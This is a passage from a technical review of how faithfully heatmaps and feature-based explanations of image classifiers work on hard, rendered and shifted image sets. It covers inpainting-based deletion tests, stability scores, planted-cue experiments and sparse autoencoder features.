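Other repairs leave the network unchanged and replace the removed pixels with more suitable values, as in ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022. Cai's team objects that many methods define importance relative to a particular baseline. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scores a pixel for how it differs from black. If the tester instead replaces that pixel with a colour close to its neighbours, the test measures the effect of a different change, and a low score may only reflect the mismatch.

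Inpainting uses a program to fill the gap with plausible content. Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, applied it to ImageNet photographs in which annotators had outlined the parts of each object. They added up the importance that a heatmap gave to each part, removed the parts in order of their totals, and filled the gaps using a network called MI-GAN. They tested seven explanation methods this way on four vision transformers. They report that the inpainted images were closer to the originals than images with masked pixels were, according to a measure of the distance between image sets.

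The way removed pixels were filled affected the methods' ranking. The method Beyond Intuition did very well when the pixels were masked, but lost its advantage when they were painted in. Badisa and Channappayya conclude that masking had favoured some methods unfairly. However, the differences between methods were so small that their order could easily change on another sample of images. On one of the transformers, average accuracy as the most important parts were removed ranged only from 22.3% to 24.0%, where lower is better.

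The painting program can also put evidence back into the image. Badisa and Channappayya rejected two programs because they redrew the missing parts, and chose MI-GAN because it filled the gaps with background. This is sensible for ordinary photographs but could cause trouble on ImageNet-A, because painting sea floor over the stingray would add more of the background that seems to have led the model to predict "volcano". The probability of "volcano" might rise after the tester removed the animal, partly because of the new paint.

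A program trained on photographs may also work poorly on tattoos and sketches. It could add photographic texture to a drawing, making it unusual in a new way, or replace an unusual detail with a typical one, making the picture easier to classify. The method also needs outlines of object parts, and Badisa and Channappayya limit it to pictures of single objects. On a hard set, I would use at least two fillings and trust only the differences between explanation methods that appear with every filling.

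### Do rankings carry over between sets?

Results from Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the best method on ordinary photographs may not be the best on hard ones, which is a reason to score heatmaps on hard sets too. They compared 14 methods on eight image sets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. Two of the methods were DeepLIFT, which traces how each unit in the network differs from its value on a reference picture, and DeepSHAP, a slower version that averages over several references. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the pictures by most measures. The two performed about equally on small colour photographs, and DeepLIFT did better on most of the handwritten digits by nearly every measure.

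These sets differ in image size as well as content. The digits are 28 pixels wide and the ImageNet pictures 224, and the team used a different network for each size. Results were much more alike among the three sets of large pictures, which all used the same network design. ImageNet and ImageNet-A share both the network and the picture size, so rankings may change less between them than one would expect from the digit results.

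The methods' rankings also varied from picture to picture within a set. Gevaert's team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods in the same order on every picture and 0 if the order is random. Most scores had a fairly low alpha, and insertion's was among the lowest. An average over a small hard set could therefore favour one method by chance.

Nourelahi's study had more encouraging results. Averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the best three methods on deletion, insertion and both localisation scores. The results were similar on a random set of photographs, including some the networks misclassified, and on a set with only correct predictions.

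LIMA's tests allow a more direct comparison, because they cover correct and wrong predictions by the same networks. For CLIP, the four older methods ranked in almost the same order by insertion score on both. RISE came first, ViT-CX second, and the other two swapped places by a tiny margin. On the bird photographs, RISE beat HSIC-Attribution whether the network was right or wrong. The rankings changed more for ImageBind and LanguageBind. EAC, which scores objects found by Segment Anything, was second of the four on correct predictions for both networks, but on mistakes it was last for ImageBind and first for LanguageBind.

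RISE is therefore a reasonable first choice among the older methods for testers who want to know what supports the true label. On the misclassified birds, it even beat the best version of the 2024 search method, with an insertion score of 0.224 against 0.177. The 2024 paper left RISE out of its table for misclassified birds, and the comparison appeared only in the follow-up.

All of these comparisons on mistakes use the true label as the target, so they do not show which methods best explain the wrong label that the network chose. The methods could rank differently for that label. The misclassified photographs also came from ordinary ImageNet and bird collections, where mistakes may have different causes than on ImageNet-A. A tester who needs to rank methods for a particular hard set should compare them on that set, state the target label, and include a random pixel ranking as a baseline.

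## Whether explanations hold across drawings, paintings and corruptions

Deletion and insertion test a heatmap on one picture at a time. A tester can also compare the explanations for two pictures of the same thing, such as a photograph and a cartoon of a violin. Whether the explanations should match depends on what the classifier used to recognise the violin in each picture.

If the classifier relies on the violin's outline in both the photograph and the cartoon, a faithful heatmap marks the outline in both. But the classifier might rely on the varnished wood in the photograph and on the outline in the cartoon, which has no wood grain. A faithful heatmap must then change. A change is a fault in the explanation only when it doesn't reflect a change in what the classifier relies on, for example when the heatmap moves from the outline to the blank paper although the classifier still relies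 on the outline.

A stability score measures how similar two explanations are, so it cannot separate these cases.

| What the classifier uses | What the heatmaps mark | Stability | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline in both | Outline in both | high | yes |
| Wood, then outline | Wood, then outline | low | yes |
| Outline in both | Outline, then paper | low | no |
| Wood, then outline | Outline in both | high | no |

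An explanation method that highlighted the same central blob in every picture would be perfectly stable, whatever the classifier's reasons were. A low stability score counts against a method only if the tester has other grounds for thinking that the classifier's reasons stayed the same.

### Pictures with and without an original

The assumption that a heatmap should stay the same when an image is altered is most plausible for slight damage, such as a little noise. Every picture in ImageNet-C has an undamaged original with the object in the same place, so a tester can compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. If an alteration moves the object, the tester can realign the altered image's heatmap with the original's before comparing them.

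ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have no such originals. A cartoon violin may fill the picture while a photographed one lies in a corner, and subtracting one heatmap from the other would mostly measure where the violins are. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, make the same point about natural distribution shifts in general. (They are a different team from the Li group that cropped ImageNet-A.)

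With renditions, a tester can compare only classes or parts. For example, heatmaps of photographed violins might place an average of 40% of the credit on the strings, 35% on the body and 25% on the background. For cartoon violins, the shares might be 15%, 60% and 25%, so a quarter of the credit has moved from the strings to the body. To judge whether that is a large shift, the tester should split the photographs into two random halves and measure how much the shares differ between them. Someone must also outline the parts in every picture, and the averages hide differences between individual cartoons.

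Some evidence suggests that networks match sketches to photographs better by class than by individual object. *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (2019) cites earlier work in which networks trained only on photographs represented sketches and photographs of the same category increasingly alike in higher layers. Matching a sketch to one particular object improved substantially with extra training. Similar representations can come from different visual cues, so this doesn't settle whether the explanations should match.

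### Comparing heatmaps when the label stays the same

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, used paired pictures and kept only pairs with the same predicted label. They altered each picture in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, added noise and heavy JPEG compression. For each remaining pair, they averaged three measures of similarity:

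$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{3}\left(S + \frac{\rho + 1}{2} + J\right)$$

Here $S$ is structural similarity, which compares local patterns in the two heatmaps and equals 1 if they are identical. $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the heatmaps across all 150,528 input values. $J$ is the number of input values in the top 100 of both heatmaps, divided by the number in the top 100 of either.

The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over four networks. GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but samples points at random. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on pictures with patches hidden.

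| Method | Structural similarity | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The figures in the final column work out only if the rank score is $(\rho+1)/2$, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. Integrated Gradients scores 0.603, which is a correlation of about 0.21. That is much too weak for Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar to describe its order of importance as preserved.

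Grad-CAM's lead may be largely due to its coarse heatmaps. The paper describes them as 7 by 7 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, and a 20-pixel shift is less than one cell. The paper also doesn't describe moving or rotating the second heatmap back before the comparison. If this wasn't done, a detailed heatmap that followed a small object perfectly through the shift could have a top-100 overlap of zero. This could also explain why stability was lower for alterations that move the object (0.497) than for changes to brightness and noise (0.557).

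Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. It reports that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs kept their label on average, but the highest rates it gives for the five alterations average only 40.8%. It also reports that Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores for individual networks range from 0.790 to 0.829, which is impossible if their mean is 0.722. The 20-pixel shift reportedly left only 0.1% of predictions unchanged, which is hard to believe because such networks are usually trained on randomly placed crops.

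The other two image sets are less informative, and the study as a whole is more useful for its design than for its numbers. For COCO, a set of everyday scenes, the researchers replaced each network's last layer with one for 80 labels and apparently never trained the new layer, so the heatmaps explain more or less arbitrary predictions. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they kept the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

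### What the restriction gains and loses

Keeping only pairs with the same predicted label avoids comparing heatmaps that explain different labels. If noise changes the prediction from "violin" to "guitar", even a faithful method may produce a different heatmap. If the model labels the stingray photograph "volcano" both before and after noise is added, a tester can still compare the two heatmaps, even though the label is wrong.

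A model can give both images in a pair the same label for different reasons, though. A pair passes even if the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this and suggest also limiting the change in confidence, but they did not test how that would affect the scores.

Testing only pictures that keep their label can discard most of a hard set. When the top two labels have nearly equal scores, slight damage can swap them, so the remaining pictures tend to have a clear top label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 ordinary photographs keep their label under noise, but only 300 of 1,000 hard ones do. If both sets had a stability score of 0.7, that score would describe most of the ordinary photographs but only the least fragile third of the hard ones. The share of pictures that remain should therefore appear beside every score, as it does in this paper.

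With renditions, the nearest equivalent is to keep only pictures that the classifier labels correctly. At the accuracies measured in the zoom study, this would remove almost two thirds of ImageNet-R for ResNet-50 and about an eighth for CLIP ViT-L/14. A comparison of the two networks' heatmaps would then use different pictures for each network. Keeping only pictures that both networks label correctly would fix this but leave an even easier set.

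The discarded pairs can also be the most informative. If a little noise changes a model's prediction from "stingray" to "volcano", the two pictures are still nearly identical, and a useful explanation should help show why the prediction changed.

### Scoring the changed predictions as well

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, use both kinds of pair. Their consistency score is the average structural similarity between heatmaps when the label stays the same, after undoing any rotation, shift or flip. Their sensitivity score is the average of one minus the similarity when the label changes. Some of these changes come from altering the picture, and others come from running an earlier version of the network, saved during training, on the same picture. The final score is

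$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

If none of the alterations moves the picture, the fixed blob has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE score is 0. Undoing a shift would move the blob, so its scores would then be less extreme. A method that scores 0.9 on consistency and 0.5 on sensitivity gets 0.64, less than the ordinary average of 0.7, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score.

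Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five image sets, including birds, flowers and satellite pictures. Grad-CAM had the best overall score at 64.66%, followed by a blurring variant of Integrated Gradients at 63.23% and Integrated Gradients itself at 61.33%. Scores were higher for transformers than for convolutional networks in nearly every combination of method and image set. Grad-CAM did worst with a ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, where it scored 44.01%.

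The team blames that result on Grad-CAM's broad highlighted areas, which make small differences hard to see. But a change of label shows only that the computation changed in some way. As with the foxes, the evidence for both labels may lie on the same part of the animal, and COSE would then give a faithful heatmap a lower score for not moving. It would also give a higher score to a heatmap that jumped to a random place whenever the label changed.

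The team in this study deliberately trained the networks on the same kinds of alterations used in the test, so the altered images are not a distribution shift. A network that has learned to ignore flips should treat a flipped picture as it did the original, so if the heatmap changes, the explanation method is more likely to be the cause. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cartoon shown to a network trained on photographs, because the network itself may process the cartoon differently.

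### A drop in faithfulness at new locations

Li, Qiao and colleagues studied a natural shift without paired images, using about 11,000 camera-trap photographs of animals from four locations. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on three of the locations and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each location. They compared Grad-CAM's insertion scores at the familiar and unfamiliar locations instead of comparing heatmaps with each other. They scaled each network's output for the correct label to 1, which should reduce the effect of different starting values.

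The table also shows results for GroupDRO and IRM, two training methods that aim to help networks cope with unfamiliar data.

| Training | Familiar locations | New location | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.778 | 0.584 | 24.9% |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 19.5% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 15.0% |

(The paper's text gives 20.8% for GroupDRO, but its scores imply 19.5%.) The team concludes that GroupDRO and IRM produced less robust explanations than standard training. The table hardly supports this, since both had smaller drops and GroupDRO had the highest score at the new location. IRM's small drop is less impressive because its score was already low at the familiar locations.

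The paper says that explanations can become unreliable even when the prediction is correct, and illustrates this with heatmaps that highlight tree branches. But the average scores appear to include incorrect predictions, and the network with standard training labelled only 46.1% of the photographs from new locations correctly. If the correctly labelled photographs had kept the old average of 0.778, an average of 0.42 on the mislabelled ones would explain the entire drop. That would not be surprising, since insertion scores for the true label also fell sharply on CLIP's mistakes.

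Errors probably don't fully explain the differences in insertion score, however. The location with the highest insertion score, 0.644, had an accuracy of 42.1%, while the one with the lowest, 0.517, had an accuracy of 49.8%. Separate scores for correct and wrong predictions would show how much errors matter.

The team also measures stability without pairs. They blend photographs of the same animal from two locations, then check whether the heatmap for the blended picture matches the same blend of the two original heatmaps. They score the mismatch as a loss, scaled so that standard training averages 1.000. Lower values mean greater stability.

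A low loss doesn't by itself show whether heatmaps are faithful. CGC, a method that trains networks to give consistent heatmaps, had a loss of 0.387 but an insertion score of only 0.298, about half that of standard training. In another experiment, on everyday photographs, the team removed the part of their own method's training that encourages consistency and kept only a penalty on large heatmap values. The loss improved from 0.773 to 0.364, but the insertion score fell from 0.772 to 0.698. Heatmaps with values close to zero can't differ by much, which may be why they look so stable. Stability and faithfulness can also improve together. On the camera-trap photographs, the team's full method, which trains the network to reduce this same loss, had both the lowest loss (0.221) and the highest insertion score (0.644).

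Neither Li's team nor the other two teams tested heatmaps on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-A. Their results cover slight image corruptions and new camera positions, and give little evidence about cartoons.

### Does a "violin" feature respond to every violin?

Explanations based on a network's internal features avoid part of the pairing problem. A feature can have a single value for the whole picture, so a tester can compare its values for a photograph and a cartoon even if the violins are in different places. The feature may be one unit of the network, called a neuron, or a concept vector, which is a combination of many units that represents a concept.

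Sparse autoencoders are a newer way to find such features. They turn the network's internal values $x$ into a much longer list $z$, of which only a few entries are active for any one picture, and then try to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the copy $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises active entries in $z$. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the pictures that activate it.

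Renditions can directly test these labels. A feature labelled "violin" might respond to 95% of photographed violins and 2% of other photographs, so the label looks right on photographs alone. If the feature responds to only 20% of sketched violins, a better label would be "photographed violin". If it responds to 90% of sketched violins but also to 70% of sketched chairs and dogs, it is probably responding to pencil lines. The test therefore needs a control set of other objects in the same style.

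A good scoring rule should give a lower score to a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests for this by adding random pictures to a concept's set of pictures until the set is twice as large, so that a neuron that matched the original concept responds to only half of the new set. But even a rule that passes this test cannot show that a "violin" feature responds only to photographs of violins if the test set contains only photographs.

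*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) gives an early example of a neuron whose response depends on style. The neuron, in an older network trained on ImageNet called Inception v1, responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones. By contrast, a neuron in CLIP responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". When OpenAI, which made CLIP, announced the discovery, it also noted CLIP's strong results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Neurons like the one in CLIP could help explain those results, but a few striking examples don't show how common such neurons are.

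Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have tested features on renditions, and none of those below reports how often a labelled feature responds to its object in each style. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet photographs for three networks, including DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures. They then trained simple classifiers on either a network's original output or its autoencoder's features. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

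| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23% | 62.18% | 58.19% | 75.15% |
| DINOv2 features | 83.84% | 63.38% | 61.83% | 66.31% |
| CLIP | 79.67% | 53.50% | 42.07% | 57.54% |
| CLIP features | 81.85% | 53.83% | 39.56% | 55.77% |
| ResNet | 80.14% | 28.75% | 5.00% | 27.34% |
| ResNet features | 78.28% | 25.37% | 2.61% | 23.21% |

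On these three hard sets, accuracy rose in only three of the nine comparisons, although Olson and colleagues say that the features improve generalisation to shifted images. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell for every network, and DINOv2 lost almost nine points. DINOv2's accuracy on sketches rose slightly, which would be odd if an autoencoder trained on photographs discards the information needed for drawings.

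These accuracies measure how much information about the class all the features retain together, but they do not test individual labels. The classifier could recognise a photographed violin from one feature and a cartoon violin from ten others, and its accuracy would not show this.

Olson and colleagues also examined individual features by checking whether the classes that activate a feature form a natural category. If a feature responds to three classes and the smallest category that contains them has four, its coverage is 0.75. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. Some of these features matched categories such as whales or woodwind instruments. It would be easy to check with rendition sets whether the "whale" feature also responds to a whale in a cartoon or a tattoo.

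Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used these features to guide further training of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They penalised the network for activating features that the original CLIP had not activated on the same picture. Accuracy was 78.5% on ImageNet-R and 53.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. A simple penalty on any change to the network's output, which ignores the features, gave 78.6% and 53.1%. Using the features made almost no difference to accuracy on either test set, and the team calls its overall gains over the simple penalty marginal.

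Morelli and colleagues value their method more for making the changes from further training interpretable. CLIP had mistaken one picture for a schooner, and further training corrected the label by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature and weakening a "schooner" feature. But the team analysed the features only on the ordinary ImageNet test set. ImageNet-Sketch covers both classes, so researchers could use the same autoencoder to test whether the two features distinguish sketched pirate ships from sketched schooners.

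*ConceptScope* (2025) offers indirect evidence that concepts found in photographs remain meaningful in sketches. It measures how often visual concepts occur in ImageNet's training photographs and uses these frequencies to group the test images in ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. Across 34 models, accuracy followed the same pattern over the groups in both test sets. That would be surprising if the concept scores were meaningless on sketches, but it doesn't show that any particular label is right.

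*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tested labels under a different shift, tracking labelled parts of CLIP across photographs of cars from different years. Their activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the true share of yellow cars and 0.71 with the true share of convertibles. A similar study could replace the years with styles and check whether the activity of a "violin" feature tracks the share of violins in sets of paintings, toys and sketches.

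*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks proposed neuron labels with generated pictures. The labels scored 84.40% on a network for ordinary scenes and 75.45% on one for aerial images, which look quite different from the generated pictures. The score for CLIP-Dissect, an older labelling method, fell from 56.90% to 43.16%. The two networks have different neurons, so the lower scores don't show that any one neuron changed its meaning.

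The same paper describes a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes. When the researchers disabled it, accuracy fell mostly on cats and their relatives. Disabling a feature gives stronger evidence than observing its response, because a feature can respond to a violin without affecting the prediction. With rendition sets, a tester could disable a "violin" feature and measure the loss of accuracy separately for photographed, painted and sketched violins. If accuracy fell only on the photographs, the feature would not explain how the network recognises violins in paintings and sketches.

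## Experiments in which the true cause is known

Natural hard images such as the stingray photograph come with no record of what the model used to classify them, so some researchers add a known cue to the training pictures, such as a watermark that appears with only one label. They then train a network on these pictures and check whether heatmaps mark the cue.

The hard part is confirming that the network uses the cue, because otherwise a heatmap that marks something else could be correct.

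### Birds in the sky, dogs in a bamboo forest

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it skies and forests without animals. It gave the matching label 97% of the time.

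They then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with two reference maps. One was an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. The other weighted this ideal map by the method's own heatmap of the background without the animal. Structural similarity to the weighted reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the team concluded that the methods could identify the planted background.

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture. It had the best score against the weighted reference, 0.98, but scored only 0.075 against the ideal map. The high score calls for some caution because a method that produces nearly blank heatmaps would match a reference based on its own output, and VarGrad may have done this.

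Testing the network on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough for an answer, but not that the network ignores the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a model trained on the same data could reach high accuracy on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. They add that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows the outline of a dog. A heatmap that partly marked the dog could therefore have been faithful and still lost points.

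### Making the cue necessary

Zhou's team closed this gap by randomly reassigning the labels on photographs of two bird species, usually a pair that is easy to confuse, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the new labels. They then chose one of the two labels and altered every photograph that had it, using a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted hue or a stripe of noise. A network that does not use the alteration should get about half the labels right. Its chance of getting 190 of 200 test labels right is about $10^{-44}$.

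The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch and studied the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They measured the share of a heatmap's credit that fell in the region $R$ where the alteration could appear, with $s_i$ as the credit for pixel $i$:

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

These networks rely almost entirely on the alteration, so the share should be close to 100%. None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM and LIME, consistently came close. The best, a version of SHAP, gave 69% of its credit to regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would give those regions 40%, so SHAP's score was slightly less than halfway between random and correct.

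The share should also rise during training, as a network becomes more accurate by relying more on the alteration. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration.

Heatmaps had particular trouble with missing cues. If a watermark always means "tern A", a network can answer "tern B" because there is no watermark. A faithful map should then mark the place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The same difficulty could arise with renditions. If a classifier rejects "lion" for a sculpture because it lacks fur, the image has no fur pixels for a heatmap to highlight.

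In another experiment, the team kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so the bird became a useful clue again. They used the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second, to calculate how much credit the alteration should get. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the network classifies every image correctly when the alteration is available. On its own, the alteration raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. When added after the bird, it raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1. The average gain is at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit.

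Many heatmaps fell outside the allowed range. This is weaker evidence against them than the fully shuffled experiment provides, because the calculation concerns accuracy over a whole data set, while a heatmap explains one prediction.

### Rules that involve several objects

A classifier may also combine several cues. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests this case with SMERF, a benchmark of artificial pictures. Each picture is 64 pixels wide and has a black background with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box.

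Under the simple rules, the label depends on one object, such as whether the large box is present. Under the complex rules, it depends on a combination of objects. Under one such rule, the letter decides the label if the small box is absent, but if the small box is present, the label depends on whether the large box is present.

The team tested the network separately on every combination of objects, up to 12 in all, and it was nearly perfect on each. This check is stricter than overall accuracy, which can stay high even if the network relies on a shortcut that fails on only one combination. But it cannot show whether the network uses a whole box or only its corners.

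A heatmap succeeded if more than half its credit fell on the objects that mattered. This is a demanding standard, since the large box covers only 2.4% of the picture. With simple rules, most methods met this standard on average, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, but plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did not. With complex rules, every method's average fell. Only one method succeeded on all the combinations for a complex rule, and it did so for just one of the five rules.

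Integrated Gradients highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a viewer could not tell from its maps which rule the network was following. In some maps, the large box looked most important even though it played no part.

The black background probably helped some methods. Integrated Gradients, for example, could assign importance only to the white objects when it used its usual black baseline. Scores dropped when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method scored far below the passing mark on the worst-performing group of pictures, even when the rules were simple.

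### A network with weights set by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand to remove any doubt about what the network uses. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in a picture. To detect a target colour $(R, G, B)$ in a pixel with values $(r, g, b)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

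Each $I$ is 1 if the pixel's value matches the target and 0 otherwise, so $C$ is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every coloured pixel therefore counts equally in favour of its own colour and, because of the softmax, against the others.

The team compared heatmaps with this known answer and found that whether a method passed could depend on its settings. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the background. The background's colour values were 20 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255, so the two baselines would look almost the same to a person. LIME's result depended on which program divided the picture into patches. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a label with evidence against it.

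These results matter for sketches because their purely black lines would get no credit under a black baseline. A tester who uses the same baseline for ImageNet-Sketch as for photographs could blame the explanation method for a fault in the baseline.

Zhang's team also used the network to check deletion and insertion. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They then ranked the explanation methods by each score and compared each ranking with the true ranking.

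| Score | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

When the network reacted unpredictably, insertion was almost no help in telling which methods were faithful. This directly supports the concern that unusual pictures with holes distort such scores. Trained networks may react more predictably than this one, so the size of the effect on ImageNet-A is unknown.

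*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a planted cue to check its own faithfulness tests, with a more encouraging result. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored higher than the original on those tests and also matched the planted cue better. However, with only two methods to rank, it is fairly easy for the tests and the cue to agree.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

In all these experiments, the tester knows where the cue is, but someone examining a real classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training pictures for one label a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

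The check adds a cue to pictures that lack it and that the network hasn't given the label associated with that cue. If more than 85% of the predictions switch to that label, the network counts as relying on the cue. If fewer than 10% switch for every pairing of cue and label, the network counts as normal. Passing the 85% threshold doesn't prove that the network ignores everything else in the picture.

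The team then measured the structural similarity of heatmaps to each other, or to an ideal map that marks only the cue. The table shows the results for tags on the dog photographs.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tagged pictures, against the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network, tagged pictures, against the same ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
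| Network that uses the tag against the normal network, untagged pictures | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so a heatmap that marks the tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps matched the ideal map better than those of the network that used the tag. This may be partly because the tag fills little of the picture. The ideal map and a sparse heatmap are then both blank almost everywhere, so the measure counts them as similar. The two kinds of network were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the network that used the tag and 0.46 for the normal one.

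The last row covers pictures without the tag, which may be all that a tester has. The team concludes that a tester would get no warning from the heatmaps there. By their own guideline, however, scores of about 0.4 indicate only weak similarity between two maps, so the networks' maps did differ. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a tester normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and even a visible difference would not point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

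A network's reliance on a blurred background was even harder to reveal. The heatmap methods struggled even when the tester knew about the blur, and so did TCAV, which measures how strongly a label responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures.

The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a planted cue and nobody had warned them, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4, while those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training pictures gave a median of 3. The explanations made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the classifier. After a warning about possible cues, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

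The 54 participants in the 2020 study were more suspicious. They gave classifiers that relied on planted backgrounds median ratings of 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A whole background may be easier to notice than a tag, but the studies also differed in other ways.

### Pictures with no correct label

ImageNet-O pictures have no heatmap for the true label to compare against. If a classifier labels a Tyrannosaurus rex "triceratops", a faithful heatmap can show only what in the picture supported that label. It might mark the head and legs, which would look sensible even though the label is wrong.

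A heatmap can also hide how weak the evidence was. Suppose the raw score for "triceratops" is 8 and the other 999 labels all score 0. The softmax gives "triceratops" a probability of 0.75. A picture of a real triceratops might score 15, for a probability above 0.999. If the credits sum to the raw score, the second map contains almost twice as much credit as the first. But software often rescales every map to the same range before displaying it, so the two could look identical. For pictures with no correct label, testers should therefore report the total credit beside the map.

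Adebayo and colleagues came closest to testing this case in 2020. They made heatmaps for small pictures of clothing, using a network trained on clothing and networks trained on other images, such as handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs. The digit network had no correct label for a shoe. The table compares the digit and ImageNet networks' maps with the clothing network's maps of the same pictures.

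| Method | Digit network, structural similarity | Digit network, rank correlation | ImageNet network, structural similarity | ImageNet network, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | -0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The maps often looked alike, but for most methods their pixel rankings were unrelated. The team rightly warns against judging such maps by eye, but the similarity doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. The clothes appear on a black background, so a digit network given a shoe can hardly base its answer on anything but the shoe. Two faithful maps could therefore both be shaped like a shoe, even if one explains the label "shoe" and the other explains "7". The low rank correlations don't indicate a fault either, because the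 maps explain different labels from different networks.

The experiment also lacks a useful baseline. The team reports that random noise has almost zero similarity to a heatmap, but any two maps with blank borders would score higher. Comparing the maps of two different shoes would show how much of the similarity comes from the pictures' shared layout.

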